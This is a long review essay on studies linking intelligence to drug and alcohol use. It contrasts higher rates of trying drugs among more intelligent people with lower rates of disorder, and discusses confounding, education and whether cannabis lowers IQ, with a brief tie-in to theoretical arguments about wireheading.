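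The odds ratios sound larger than the differences they describe. The Independent reported that 15.9 per cent of the women in the 1970 cohort and 35.4 per cent of the men had used cannabis by the age of 30. If the odds for women were 1.5 times higher in each third of scores than in the third below, the odds in the top third would be 2.25 times those in the bottom third. Given the average of 15.9 per cent, about 21 per cent of women in the top third would have used cannabis, compared with 11 per cent in the bottom third, so most women in both groups would not have used it.

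The two cohorts agree more closely than they appear to in the table. If scores follow the usual bell curve, people in the top third average about 33 IQ points more than people in the bottom third. Odds ratios of 2.25 and 2.35 between those groups are therefore equivalent to about 1.45 and 1.48 per 15 points. The corresponding figures for women in the 1958 cohort were 1.30 for cannabis and 1.66 for cocaine.

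Both studies found weaker links in men. In the 1970 cohort, the results held after White and Batty adjusted for social class and psychological distress at 16. Higher IQ at ten was also linked to more use of cannabis, cocaine, ecstasy and amphetamines at 30.

### Evolutionary novelty

*Intelligence and Substance Use* (Kanazawa and Hellberg, 2010) offered an evolutionary explanation, the Savanna-IQ Interaction Hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, the human brain is adapted to life on the African savanna more than 10,000 years ago, and general intelligence evolved to handle problems that were new to the species. More intelligent people should therefore take more readily to things their ancestors on the savanna never had. Beer is about 8,000 years old, and chemists first isolated morphine in 1806, so the hypothesis predicts that more intelligent people will drink, smoke and take drugs more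 than others.

Kanazawa and Hellberg tested this on two cohorts. One was the British 1958 cohort that White and colleagues had used, so the British result does not independently confirm their finding. At 42, its members said whether they had ever tried each of 13 drugs and, if so, whether they had done so in the past year. The other cohort, Add Health, was American. Its members took a vocabulary test at an average age of 15, and at about 22 they said how many times in the past 30 days they had used marijuana, cocaine, LSD, crystal meth and heroin.

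The next table shows how much substance use changed, in standard deviations, when intelligence was one standard deviation higher. The figures are adjusted for education, earnings, religion, family background and other characteristics.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | +0.14 (how often), +0.10 (how much) | +0.06 |
| Tobacco | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Illegal drugs | +0.08 | +0.01 (not statistically significant) |

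The hypothesis predicts a positive association between intelligence and use in every case. It fails for tobacco in Britain, and there is no clear effect for illegal drugs in the United States. In Britain, the correlation between intelligence and drug use was only 0.064 before any adjustment, so intelligence accounted for about 0.4 per cent of the variation. Being married at 23 was associated with a decrease in drug use more than four times as large as the increase associated with 15 extra IQ points.

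Kanazawa and Hellberg suggested that the countries differed because Britain had campaigned harder against smoking and the United States harder against drugs. They argued that intelligent people might respond more to such campaigns because government warnings are evolutionarily novel too. With this addition, the hypothesis can fit almost any result, because the novelty of the substance could explain why an intelligent person smokes and the novelty of the warnings could explain why one doesn't.

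The two surveys may have given different results for illegal drugs because they asked different questions. Kanazawa and Hellberg thought this unlikely because, they said, both surveys measured how often or how much people used substances. But for illegal drugs, the British survey asked whether people had ever tried them, while the American one counted uses in the past month. Someone who took LSD twice as a student would count as a user in the British survey but not in the American one. Wilmoth (2012), in *Intelligence and Past Use of Recreational Drugs*, used another American survey, which asked whether people had ever tried various drugs. More intelligent people were generally more likely to have tried marijuana, cocaine and several others. This suggests that the wording matters more than the country, although Wilmoth's participants were also from an earlier generation than the Add Health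 teenagers.

Wilmoth also found that the link typically disappeared or reversed at high levels of intelligence. The savanna hypothesis gives no reason to expect that.

Few specialists accept the theory behind the hypothesis. Penke, Borsboom and colleagues (2011), in *Evolutionary psychology and intelligence research cannot be integrated the way Kanazawa (2010) suggests*, rejected its two main assumptions, that general intelligence is a specialised adaptation and that it is adapted to evolutionary novelty. According to the psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman, 35 leading researchers, including Steven Pinker and Ian Deary, submitted this reply. One difficulty is that a specialised ability, such as recognising faces, evolves because the same problem keeps coming up, and new problems by definition do not.

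### Openness to experience

A simpler explanation is that intelligent people are more curious. Psychologists call this appetite for new ideas and sensations "openness to experience." Kaufman (2014), in *How Does IQ Relate to Personality?*, describes it as the part of personality most relevant to IQ. In a survey of 394 people, *Alternative beliefs in psychedelic drug users* found that openness also correlated with frequent use of cannabis (0.22) and psychedelics (0.26).

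A rough calculation shows that a modest difference in openness could by itself produce the link between intelligence and drug use. If openness were the only connection, the correlation between intelligence and drug use would equal the correlation of intelligence with openness multiplied by that of openness with drug use. Taking 0.3 for the first, which is towards the upper end of usual estimates, and 0.22 for the second gives 0.066. The correlation in the 1958 cohort was 0.064. The close match is partly luck, since the figures come from different people and different measures of drug use.

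Kanazawa and Hellberg suggest that openness and sensation seeking may be the immediate causes through which intelligence leads to drug use, with evolution as the deeper cause. They therefore don't treat openness as a rival explanation. To separate the savanna hypothesis from curiosity, a researcher would need to study something new to the species but familiar to the person. Coffee comes close. In Kanazawa and Hellberg's data, American teenagers who had coffee or tea for breakfast on school days had an average intelligence score of 99.5, against 98.5 for the others. After adjustment, the link was no longer statistically significant by the usual standard. A one-point gap is weak support for the savanna hypothesis, and curiosity could explain it too.

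A direct test of whether openness explains the link between IQ and drug use would measure openness in childhood, before any drug use, and see whether the link disappears among equally open people. Kanazawa and Hellberg had no measure of openness, and White and Batty left the explanation to future research. Measuring openness before drug use would matter because drugs may themselves change personality. *Personality changes related to presence and treatment of substance use (disorders)*, a systematic review, cites a study of college students in which heavier cannabis use was associated with increases in openness, though research on adults found no such association.

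Intelligent people may also judge the risks differently. White, quoted in The Week's *Why are smart kids more likely to do drugs?*, suggested that the likely mechanism was openness together with "an educated view of risk". On this view, intelligent people see friends occasionally smoke cannabis without much harm and conclude that they can do the same. Dean's *A Stimulating Sign Of High Intelligence* quotes Wilmoth's suggestion that more intelligent people may worry less about addiction because they expect to be able to stop.

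### Cannabis among English teenagers

*Childhood academic ability in relation to cigarette, alcohol and cannabis use* (Williams and Hagger-Johnson, 2017) shows when the difference appears in a later cohort of 6,059 pupils in England, followed from age 13 or 14, in 2004, to age 19 or 20. The study used results from national tests of English, mathematics and science taken at about 11 instead of an IQ test. These results have a correlation of 0.83 with general cognitive ability, and were used to divide the pupils into three equal groups.

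| Persistent cannabis use | Low ability | Medium ability | High ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 14 to 17 | 9.7% | 15.2% | 14.1% |
| Ages 18 to 20 | 10.6% | 17.4% | 20.2% |

The medium group used the most in the early years, but the high-ability group later overtook it. Williams and Hagger-Johnson suggest that the most able pupils may at first have been more wary of breaking the law. After adjustment for family background, ethnicity and long-term illness, the high-ability group's relative risk at 18 to 20, compared with the low-ability group, was 1.91 for persistent use and 1.50 for occasional use. (The paper's abstract gives 1.83 for both, apparently copied from the results on drinking.) The pattern was stronger when they excluded the 1,414 pupils who already smoked, drank or used cannabis at the start, so it concerns who takes up these substances.

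Williams and Hagger-Johnson argue that these results count against openness as an explanation, because curious teenagers would experiment for a while and then stop. But the survey's main question was whether pupils had ever tried cannabis, "even if only once", and only the final year's survey also included a question about the past 12 months. A pupil who tried cannabis once at 14 could truthfully answer yes every year after that and count as a persistent user. Open teenagers also wouldn't necessarily stop, since someone who enjoys unusual experiences may go on wanting them.

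### Tobacco

Smoking usually follows the opposite pattern in Britain. In the English cohort, high-ability pupils had a relative risk of 0.62 for persistent smoking in their mid-teens. *Early life cognitive function and health behaviours in late childhood* found that children with better early verbal ability were less likely to have tried a cigarette by age 11.

Something other than curiosity must keep intelligent British teenagers away from cigarettes, because in the survey of psychedelic users, more open people were also more likely to smoke. One candidate is self-control. *Do Executive Function and Impulsivity Predict Adolescent Health Behaviour* found that, in a cohort from the Bristol area, more intelligent children were less likely to have ever smoked but more likely to have drunk alcohol. Once the analysis included impulsivity, intelligence no longer predicted smoking, though it still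 predicted drinking. The protection that seems to come from intelligence may therefore come from being less impulsive.

White's explanation is that intelligent people act on evidence, and that the evidence against cigarettes is overwhelming. If so, the pattern should be weaker in people who grew up before the dangers were well known. *Adolescent Self-Organization and Adult Smoking and Drinking over Fifty Years of Follow-Up* studied people born in Britain in 1946, who turned 16 just as the medical case against smoking was reaching the public. Those with higher childhood ability were more likely to be light to moderate smokers. This fits White's account, but the evidence is weak because the link appeared only after adjustment for education and adult social class. The American result is harder to explain, because the Add Health teenagers grew up with a health warning on every packet and the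 more intelligent ones still smoked slightly more.

### What "ever used" can show about wireheading

Asking people whether they have ever used a drug measures the decision to start, which is the decision at issue in the argument about Gandhi's pill. The British results count against the simple prediction that people who understand a shortcut will refuse it. They also give little support to the narrower prediction that intelligent people will avoid the drugs most likely to take over their lives. Cocaine has a much stronger reputation for doing so than cannabis, yet among women born in 1958 the odds ratio for cocaine was, if anything, higher than for cannabis. Tobacco fits the prediction better, at least in Britain. Heroin would be a stronger test, but so few people try it that a cohort of several thousand provides little information.

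An agent can try a drug and still care about something other than reward. A present-goal agent may accept one dose if it believes the dose will leave its goals intact, and White and Wilmoth think intelligent people believe something close to this. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent might also use the delusion box once to see what it does, then lose interest. Someone who takes magic mushrooms once out of curiosity is more like that agent than like a rat that keeps pressing a lever for reward.

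Someone who has taken a drug once also gives the same answer to the question as someone who takes it daily, and intelligence may be related to occasional and heavy use in opposite ways. In the English cohort, for example, 79 per cent of the high-ability group drank at least once a month in both years at 18 to 20, compared with 52 per cent of the low-ability group. Yet the high-ability group was less likely to get drunk more than once a week.

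## Studies of who develops a disorder

People with higher test scores are often more likely to have tried a drug, but they are usually less likely to become addicted, need hospital treatment for drug use or die from it.

James White and David Batty, who linked higher IQ to drug use in the British cohorts, linked it to less habitual use in a study of US veterans. *Cognitive ability in early adulthood as a predictor of habitual drug use* (White, Mortensen and Batty, 2012) used the Vietnam Experience Study, a sample of men who joined the US Army between 1965 and 1971. Investigators drew the men at random from about five million veterans, whose army records included a test of verbal and arithmetic reasoning, according to *Does IQ predict total and cardiovascular disease mortality*. In 1985 and 1986, 14,362 of the men described their drug use in a telephone interview. Habitual users were those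 who had taken a drug at least once a week, either for three months or more during their service or in the past year as civilians.

| Drug | Odds ratio for higher scores | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cocaine | 0.69 | 0.61–0.78 |
| Barbiturates | 0.79 | 0.72–0.86 |
| Heroin | 0.80 | 0.73–0.88 |
| Cannabis | 0.89 | 0.86–0.93 |
| Amphetamines | 0.90 | 0.83–0.98 |
| LSD | 0.91 | 0.82–0.99 |

Men with higher scores were less likely to use any of the six drugs habitually. In Britain, by contrast, women born in 1958 were more likely to have tried cocaine if they had higher childhood IQs. The difference between the countries probably does not explain the contrast, because Wilmoth found that more intelligent Americans were also more likely to have tried cocaine.

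The table gives some support to the narrower version of Hibbard's argument, that intelligent people avoid the drugs most likely to take over their lives. The link is stronger for cocaine, barbiturates and heroin than for cannabis and LSD. Amphetamines are an exception, which is a problem for the argument because Hibbard's own example was methamphetamine. All six links became much weaker once White and colleagues adjusted for the men's social and economic position. They thought intelligence might affect drug use partly through that position, or that the position might partly be a proxy for intelligence.

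### Hospital records and deaths

Someone can smoke cannabis every week without losing control of it, so diagnoses in Nordic medical records are a closer measure of disorder than weekly use. Denmark, Norway and Sweden have tested most young men for military service and keep national registers of medical treatment, which lets researchers link an intelligence test score at 18 to diagnoses decades later.

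*Intelligence in young adulthood and alcohol use disorders* (Just-Østergaard, Flensborg-Madsen and colleagues, 2019) followed 3,287 men born in Copenhagen between 1959 and 1961. Over an average of 36 years, 361 of them (11 per cent) were diagnosed with an alcohol disorder in hospital or entered outpatient treatment for one. Their average IQ at conscription was 91.3, compared with 101.1 for the other men. The odds of a disorder were 1.93 times as high for each standard deviation decrease in IQ, or 1.69 times as high after adjustment for parents' psychiatric history, childhood social position and circumstances around birth.

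The link was strongest for disorders that appeared early. The odds ratio was 2.57 for men who entered the records before the age of 36 and 1.47 for those who entered them later. The link was also weaker among men who had another psychiatric disorder. Of these 592 men, 38 per cent developed an alcohol disorder, and the odds ratio for lower IQ was only 1.21. Among the rest, 5 per cent developed one, and the odds ratio was 2.04. Just-Østergaard and colleagues suggest that conditions such as mood disorders raise the risk so much that intelligence matters less. Someone who drinks to relieve distress may do so even when they foresee the consequences.

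Sweden has the longest series of such studies. *Cognitive ability, alcohol use and alcohol-related harm* (Sjölund, 2015) brings together several of them, including one of 49,321 men conscripted in 1969 and 1970 and followed until 2007. Each one-point drop in IQ on the nine-point stanine scale was associated with 1.29 times the hazard of an alcohol-related hospital admission and 1.21 times the hazard of an alcohol-related death. Adjusting for the men's childhoods and their behaviour at 18 weakened these links somewhat. Adjusting for their education, occupation and income in middle age reduced the ratios to 1.06 and 1.01, so risk differed very little by IQ among men who were similar in these respects.

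Conscription data leave out women, but a second Swedish cohort, of 21,809 men and women who took an IQ test at 13, gave similar results for both sexes. Sjölund also found that lower school grades predicted alcohol-related hospital admissions among 213,395 people, and IQ did not seem to explain that link. Grades depend on effort and conduct as well as reasoning, so reasoning ability is probably not the only thing that keeps people out of hospital.

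In *Intelligence in early adulthood and subsequent hospitalization for mental disorders*, Gale, Batty and colleagues (2010) followed about a million Swedish conscripts for an average of almost 23 years. For each standard deviation of lower IQ, the hazard of hospital admission was about 1.75 times as high for alcohol disorders and 1.85 times as high for other substance use disorders.

Nordmo, Sunde and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Abilities and Educational Attainment as Antecedents of Mental Disorders*, studied 272,351 Norwegian men born in the 1970s, at ages 36 to 40. Most of the diagnoses came from general practitioners, who also see milder cases than hospitals usually do. Each additional point on the nine-point (stanine) scale of cognitive ability multiplied the odds of a diagnosis by 0.76 for chronic alcohol abuse, 0.71 for drug abuse and 0.68 for abuse of medication. The researchers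 found no clear rise in risk among men with exceptionally high scores.

These studies report results in different units and directions, so the next table converts them all to the effect of an IQ 15 points lower, before adjustment for social background.

| Study | Outcome | Odds or hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Just-Østergaard and colleagues | Alcohol disorder, hospital or clinic | 1.93 |
| Sjölund | Alcohol-related admission | 1.66 |
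| Sjölund | Alcohol-related death | 1.46 |
| Gale and colleagues | Admission for alcohol disorder | 1.75 |
| Gale and colleagues | Admission for other drug disorder | 1.85 |
| Nordmo and colleagues | Chronic alcohol abuse, mostly GPs | 1.73 |
| Nordmo and colleagues | Drug abuse, mostly GPs | 1.98 |

The results agree well across three countries and several types of records. *Measures of General Intelligence and Risk for Alcohol Use Disorder*, which covers 573,855 Swedish men, also found that alcohol disorders became steadily less common as IQ rose.

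### Two steps to a disorder

To develop a drug use disorder, a person must start using a drug and then lose control of that use. The share of people with a disorder is the share who start multiplied by the share of those who lose control, so more intelligent people can be more likely to use drugs and still less likely to have a disorder.

Here is an invented example of two groups, one with higher test scores than the other.

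| | Higher-scoring group | Lower-scoring group |
|---|---|---|
| Use the drug | 30% | 15% |
| Users who develop a disorder | 5% | 20% |
| Have a disorder | 1.5% | 3% |

Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 people in the higher-scoring group use the drug and 15 develop a disorder. In the lower-scoring group, also 1,000 people, 150 use it and 30 develop a disorder. A survey of drug use would report an odds ratio of 2.4 for the higher-scoring group, and a study of hospital diagnoses would report one of 0.49. Both would be correct, but neither would show the largest difference: users in the lower-scoring group are four times as likely to develop a disorder as users in the higher-scoring group.

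If intelligent people are more likely to try a drug, a comparison of diagnoses understates how much less likely they are to develop a disorder once they have tried it. Suppose they are 1.3 times as likely to try it, and people with lower scores are 1.9 times as likely overall to develop a disorder. Among those who try the drug, people with lower scores would then be about 2.5 times (1.3 × 1.9) as likely to develop a disorder. This calculation requires both figures to come from the same population, so it can't combine the British surveys of drug use with the Swedish hospital records.

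Alcohol is simpler because most adults in these countries drink. If 95 per cent of one group drink and 90 per cent of another, the difference in who drinks can explain only a 6 per cent difference in disorders. Almost all of the difference in diagnoses must then arise among drinkers. It could still come from how much they drink, which dividing people into users and non-users doesn't show.

### How much people drink and how much harm it does

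In *Intelligence, alcohol consumption, and adverse consequences*, Rogne, Pedersen and Von Soest (2020) measured both drinking and its harms in the same people. They linked young Norwegian men's intelligence test scores from conscription to surveys that had followed the men since their mid-teens. The last survey included 1,126 men, at an average age of about 28.

At that age, each additional stanine was associated with 0.30 more drinking occasions in the past four weeks; the average was 4.7. (The paper's abstract gives this figure per week, but the survey question covered four weeks.) A man with an IQ of 115 would therefore drink on about 1.2 more occasions every four weeks than a man with an IQ of 85. Adjusting for family background reduced the difference by a third. At about 22, the men's scores had not been clearly associated with how often they drank. Rogne and colleagues suggest that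 longer education and high-status jobs may later lead intelligent men into circles where people drink more often.

Although the men's scores were linked to how often they drank, they had no clear link to how often the men had felt drunk in the past year, at 22 or at 28. They also did not predict the men's results on AUDIT, a ten-question test for hazardous drinking scored from 0 to 40. The average AUDIT score was 8.5. The data were consistent with a man scoring anywhere from about 0.9 points lower to 0.6 points higher on AUDIT than a man whose IQ was 30 points lower.

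This null result seems to conflict with the GP records that Nordmo and colleagues studied, which cover Norwegian men of the same generation. But an average can stay the same while the number of severe cases changes. If 2 per cent of men had a severe problem, the 885 men in the AUDIT analysis would include about 18 such men, too few to move the average much. Many disorders would also not have developed yet. In the Danish cohort, half the men who entered the records with an alcohol disorder did so after turning 36.

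An American study found a similar split between frequent and excessive drinking at a much later age. *IQ in high school as a predictor of midlife alcohol drinking patterns* (Druffner, Egan and colleagues, 2024), described in UT Southwestern's *UTSW study explores link between high school IQ and alcohol use* (2024), analysed 6,300 people who were in their final year at Wisconsin high schools in 1957. They reported their drinking in 2004, when they were about 65. Each additional IQ point went with a 1.6 per cent higher likelihood of moderate or heavy drinking rather than abstaining, which compounds to about 27 per cent over 15 points. Yet people with higher IQs were less likely to binge, which the researchers defined as having five or more drinks in one session.

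The researchers in this study did not diagnose alcohol use disorder, as PsyPost's *High school IQ predicts alcohol use patterns in midlife, study finds* points out. They defined heavy drinking as at least 60 drinks a month for men and 30 for women. A man who had two glasses of wine with dinner every evening would qualify without ever bingeing. Drinking that much is bad for his health, but it doesn't show that he has lost control of his drinking.

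Among the Swedish conscripts, by contrast, Sjölund found that men with lower IQ scores drank more in total and had riskier drinking patterns, so drinking and harm both fell as IQ rose. Rogne and colleagues suspect that changes in Scandinavian drinking habits explain why their younger Norwegians differed. The Swedish alcohol results therefore contain no reversal for the two-step arithmetic to explain.

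### Problem drinking in Britain

Two British cohorts are exceptions to the usual pattern for harm. In *Childhood mental ability and adult alcohol intake and alcohol problems* (2008), Batty, Deary and colleagues studied 8,170 members of the 1970 cohort. Those with higher ability at ten reported more alcohol problems at 30. Each standard deviation of higher ability went with 1.38 times the odds for women and 1.17 times for men, and studies of drug use also found a stronger link for women. People with higher ability also drank more, and more often. Batty and colleagues called the results unexpected.

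Hatch, Jones and colleagues (2007), in *Childhood cognitive ability and adult mental health*, found the same direction among 1,875 people born in 1946. At 53, they answered the four CAGE questions, which doctors use to screen for alcohol abuse. The questions ask whether a person has ever

- felt they ought to cut down on drinking,
- been annoyed by other people's criticism of it,
- felt bad or guilty about it,
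- had a drink first thing in the morning to steady their nerves or get rid of a hangover.

Two or more positive answers suggested possible abuse. Each extra point on a set of ability tests taken at age eight raised the odds of giving two or more positive answers by 5 per cent, and adjusting for education, income and social class made no difference.

A conscientious person who drinks a little too much could easily answer yes to the first and third questions. To check for this, Hatch and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different outcome, drinking more than 21 units of alcohol a week, and found similar results. This makes it unlikely that the more able people were simply worrying over small amounts, but someone can drink more than 21 units a week without being dependent on alcohol.

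The British results may also differ from the Nordic ones because the surveys included milder problems. If intelligent people drink more but are less likely to progress to severe dependence, mild problems could rise with IQ while hospital admissions fall. Alternatively, intelligent people with serious problems may be better at staying out of the records. Neither explanation accounts for two other cohort studies, cited by Just-Østergaard and colleagues, that found no link between intelligence and alcohol problems.

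### What happens after someone starts

Few of these studies show whether intelligence helps people who already use a drug. The British surveys of drug use measured the first step. The Norwegian and Wisconsin questions about drinking measured how often or how much people drank, which lies between the two steps. Hospital admissions, GP diagnoses, deaths and the British scores for problem drinking all reflect both steps combined. So does habitual use in the Vietnam Experience Study, because the study counted both men who had never tried heroin and men who had tried it twice and stopped as non-habitual users.

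Rogne and colleagues came closest to testing the second step on its own. They asked whether frequent drinking did less harm to men with higher intelligence scores. When the men were 28, they removed the three AUDIT questions about consumption, so that drinking a lot would not automatically count as harm. The remaining score did not rise less steeply with drinking frequency among the more intelligent men. A similar test at 22, using questions about the bad consequences of drinking, also found no protection.

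This is weak evidence against the idea that intelligent people can drink as often as others and come to less harm. Detecting a difference between two slopes takes many more people than detecting a simple link, and few of these men would have had a severe disorder. The test also covered only alcohol. A comparable study of cocaine or heroin would include only people who had tried the drug and test whether those with higher intelligence scores were less likely to become addicted.

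*The impact of AUD on death for men with different IQ scores* compared Danish men who already had an alcohol disorder with men who had high IQ scores and no disorder. Men with a disorder and the lowest scores died of natural causes at about 7.5 times the rate of the comparison group, and those in the next-lowest group at just under 7 times. This small difference may have little to do with alcohol, because people with lower scores tend to die earlier anyway. For deaths from unnatural causes, the risk among men with a disorder was about the same whatever their IQ.

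## Confounding, reverse causation and measurement

People who score high on intelligence tests are often more likely to try drugs but usually less likely to need hospital treatment for drug use, and intelligence itself may not be the reason. A confounder, such as a wealthy family, could raise a child's test score and separately change the child's drug use. Drugs could lower test scores, or medical records could miss intelligent people with a drug problem. Some of these biases distort the results for trying a drug in one direction and the results for losing control of it in the other.

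### Family income and class

Children from better-off families score higher on intelligence tests on average. If they also have more money and freedom to experiment with drugs, class will make intelligence look like a cause of drug use. It will also make intelligence look like a protection against addiction if poverty leads to addiction. Both patterns could therefore appear even if intelligence had no effect.

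There is some evidence that family class helps explain the link between higher intelligence and substance use. In one of two Dutch cohorts in *How Competent are Adolescent Bullying Perpetrators and Victims*, higher family class in early adolescence predicted more alcohol and cannabis use in early adulthood, as did higher intelligence. But class cannot be the whole explanation, because White and Batty's results for the 1970 British cohort held after they adjusted for it.

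Childhood background also explains only part of the link with addiction. When Just-Østergaard and colleagues adjusted for it, the odds ratio for alcohol disorders fell from 1.93 to 1.69, a drop of about a fifth on the logarithmic scale usually used to compare odds ratios. The true share may be larger, because adjustment can only remove differences that researchers have measured, and a father's occupation is a poor measure of how much the parents drink or how well they look after their children.

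### Education

Intelligent children tend to stay in education longer. If education then makes them less likely to use drugs, it is a mediator, meaning that intelligence affects drug use partly through education. But schooling also raises test scores, so for people tested at 18 or later it may be a confounder. Length of education can also be a proxy for intelligence, because it carries some information about reasoning ability that a short test misses.

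Researchers should adjust for a confounder, but adjusting for a mediator hides a real effect. Suppose intelligence prevents drug disorders only by keeping people in education. The table shows two invented groups of 1,000 people.

| | Higher-scoring group | Lower-scoring group |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed in education after 18 | 16 disorders among 800 people (2%) | 8 among 400 (2%) |
| Left by 18 | 14 among 200 (7%) | 42 among 600 (7%) |
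| Everyone | 30 among 1,000 (3%) | 50 among 1,000 (5%) |

In this example, raising the lower-scoring group's intelligence to the level of the other group would prevent 20 of its 50 disorders. But a researcher who adjusts for education compares people with the same schooling, finds the same rate of disorder in both groups (2 per cent at one level of schooling and 7 per cent at the other), and concludes that intelligence makes no difference. The adjusted figures show only that intelligence has no effect except through education.

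The same table could also arise if schooling had raised people's test scores and separately prevented disorders. Intelligence would then have no effect, and the adjusted result would be correct. We can't tell from the table alone which account is true, but knowing when people were tested can help, because a test at age ten comes before most differences in schooling and a test at conscription comes after many of them.

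This makes it hard to interpret Sjölund's finding that the risk of alcohol-related harm differed very little by IQ among Swedish men with similar education, jobs and incomes in middle age. Intelligence may have protected the men by getting them better jobs. But heavy drinking can make a man lose his job, in which case his income is partly a result of the drinking. Similarly, *Associations between adolescent cannabis use and young adult functioning*, an analysis of three twin studies, suggests that cannabis harms performance at secondary school, with later effects on social and economic position.

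Heyman, Dunn and Mignone (2014), in *Disentangling the Correlates of Drug Use in a Clinic and Community Sample*, tried to separate intelligence from schooling among 184 people in Boston. They recruited 77 at methadone clinics, which treat opioid addiction with a substitute drug, and the rest through advertisements. Participants took vocabulary and pattern-completion tests, answered questions about impulsive habits and described their history of drug use.

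How often people had used opiates and stimulants correlated at −0.57 with vocabulary scores and −0.66 with years of schooling. A model that included IQ, schooling, impulsivity, psychiatric symptoms, age, sex and clinic attendance then separately predicted whether people had ever used a drug and how often users had taken it. IQ predicted neither, while schooling predicted both for opiates and stimulants. People with low IQs and at least 14 years of schooling had used these drugs 1,593 times on average, compared with 2,269 times for people with high IQs and less schooling.

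Intelligence may still matter despite these results. Heyman and colleagues think the simplest interpretation is that cognitive differences led to differences in schooling, which led to differences in drug use. They suggest that classes may keep people occupied in their late teens and early twenties, when heavy drug use typically starts. On this interpretation, education is a mediator, and IQ would drop out of the model just as it does in the invented table.

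Adjusting for clinic attendance is also a problem, because the clinics admitted only people diagnosed with opiate dependence. The adjustment therefore removed much of the difference in drug use that the model was meant to explain. Schooling still predicted drug use after this adjustment, which makes it the stronger predictor in this sample. But there were few participants, and they took the tests after years of drug use.

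Education may make intelligent people more likely to try drugs but less likely to become addicted. The Dutch researchers suggest that intelligent teenagers and those from better-off families use more alcohol and cannabis because more of them go to university, where such use is common, but they did not test this explanation.

### Behaviour problems in childhood

Conduct problems, impulsivity and attention disorders may lower a child's score on an intelligence test and later make the child quicker to accept a drug. They could therefore make intelligence look protective against both trying drugs and becoming addicted. British studies found that more intelligent children were more likely to try drugs. This bias cannot explain that link and, if anything, made it look weaker.

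The bias may be large for addiction. The Christchurch Health and Development Study followed 1,265 New Zealand children for 25 years. Robinson (2005), in *Show me the child at seven*, reports that the 5 per cent with the most disturbed behaviour had rates of later problems, including substance use, 1.5 to 19 times those of the least disturbed half. In the same cohort, children with lower IQs at eight or nine were more likely to become dependent on illicit drugs. But as Heyman and colleagues note, the link between IQ and drug use shrank considerably when Fergusson and colleagues adjusted for social factors. With early behaviour problems and family background controlled for, IQ was largely unrelated to dependence on illicit drugs, though it still strongly predicted educational achievement and income.

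This is some of the best evidence against a protective effect of intelligence, but it has two weaknesses. Dependence on illicit drugs is uncommon, so a cohort of this size contains few cases and may be too small to detect a modest effect. Behaviour problems may also mediate the effect of low intelligence on dependence. A child who struggles to follow lessons may become bored and disruptive, and adjusting for the disruption would then remove part of the effect of low intelligence.

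A Norwegian study of adults with substance use disorders also suggests that childhood difficulties come first. *Cognitive Profiles of Adolescent Inpatients with Substance Use Disorder* (Becker, Lüken and colleagues, 2022) reports the study's finding that patients' adult IQs were directly related to childhood learning and attention problems but not to substance use.

In the Boston study, more impulsive people were more likely to have tried opiates or stimulants, even after adjustment for IQ and schooling. Among those who had tried them, impulsivity did not predict how often they had used them.

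### Whether drugs lower test scores

If drugs damage thinking, people who use them will score lower on intelligence tests, which would make intelligence look protective even if it has no effect on drug use. This reverse causation cannot affect the British studies that tested children at 5, 10 or 11. It could affect the conscript studies, because many conscripts had already started drinking or using drugs when they took their tests at about 18.

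The main dispute is about teenage cannabis use. *Persistent cannabis users show neuropsychological decline from childhood to midlife* (Meier, Caspi and colleagues, 2012) studied 1,037 people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972 and 1973. It compared their IQ between ages 7 and 13 with their IQ at 38, and assessed cannabis dependence in five interviews from age 18.

| Cannabis history | People | Childhood IQ | IQ at 38 |
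|---|---|---|---|
| Never used | 242 | 99.8 | 100.6 |
| Used, never dependent | 479 | 102.3 | 101.3 |
| Dependent at one interview | 80 | 96.4 | 94.8 |
| Dependent at two | 35 | 102.1 | 99.7 |
| Dependent at three or more | 38 | 99.7 | 93.9 |

The group most persistently dependent on cannabis lost about six IQ points. Those in this group who were already dependent before 18 lost about eight, while people who took up cannabis as adults showed no clear decline. The result held after adjustment for years of education. Meier and colleagues thought this adjustment probably went too far, since cannabis might lower IQ partly by making people leave school.

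The economist Ole Røgeberg replied in *Correlations between cannabis use and IQ change in the Dunedin cohort* (2013) that social class could explain the decline. According to The Conversation's *Teen cannabis use lowers IQ despite claims to the contrary*, his explanation requires that children from poorer homes start using cannabis earlier and that their IQs fall faster, especially after they leave school. His simulations showed that this could produce the Dunedin results even if cannabis had no effect on IQ. The Dunedin researchers then looked only at children from middle-class homes and found the same decline.

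Twin studies have found little sign that cannabis damages intelligence by the late teens. *Impact of adolescent marijuana use on intelligence* (2016) drew on two studies, of 789 and 2,277 twins, who took intelligence tests at ages 9 to 12 and again at 17 to 20. Cannabis users' scores fell on tests of acquired knowledge, but users did not lose significantly more IQ than their abstinent twins, and heavier use was not associated with a larger loss.

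Members of the Dunedin team reached a similar conclusion with British twins in *Associations between adolescent cannabis use and neuropsychological decline* (Meier, Caspi and colleagues, 2018). Teenagers who were dependent on cannabis at 18 had already scored about five IQ points below the others at age five. In the 57 pairs where only one twin was dependent, the dependent twins lost an average of 1.1 points between 12 and 18, and the other twins lost 1.2.

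These findings do not directly contradict the Dunedin result, because damage might appear only after decades of heavy use. Studies of middle-aged people have had mixed results. *Long-Term Cannabis Use and Cognitive Reserves and Hippocampal Volume in Midlife* reported that long-term users in the Dunedin study had lost an average of 5.5 IQ points by age 45. But in *Cannabis Use and Age‐Related Changes in Cognitive Function*, which followed 5,162 Danish men for an average of 44 years, cannabis users lost 1.3 points less than other men. Bourque and Potvin (2021), in *Cannabis and Cognitive Functioning*, concluded that shared genetic and family causes probably explain most of the link between cannabis and cognition, with a smaller contribution from brain damage.

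Even if cannabis lowers IQ, the effect seems too small to explain the conscription results. Power, Sabherwal and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligence quotient decline following frequent or dependent cannabis use in youth*, combined seven cohorts and found an average loss of about two points. The Danish men whose medical records later showed an alcohol disorder scored about ten points lower at conscription than the others. Even if all of them had used cannabis heavily as teenagers and none of the others had, a two-point loss would explain only a fifth of that gap. The Swedish cohort tested at 13, before most drinking starts, also gave similar results to the conscripts.

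Among cannabis users in the Dunedin study, the 153 who became dependent had an average childhood IQ of 98.5, nearly four points below those who never did. Cannabis cannot have caused this difference, because they took the IQ tests before they started using it. However, the comparison does not adjust for family background or sex, and most of the dependent users were men. Average childhood IQ also did not fall steadily from the least to the most persistently dependent users.

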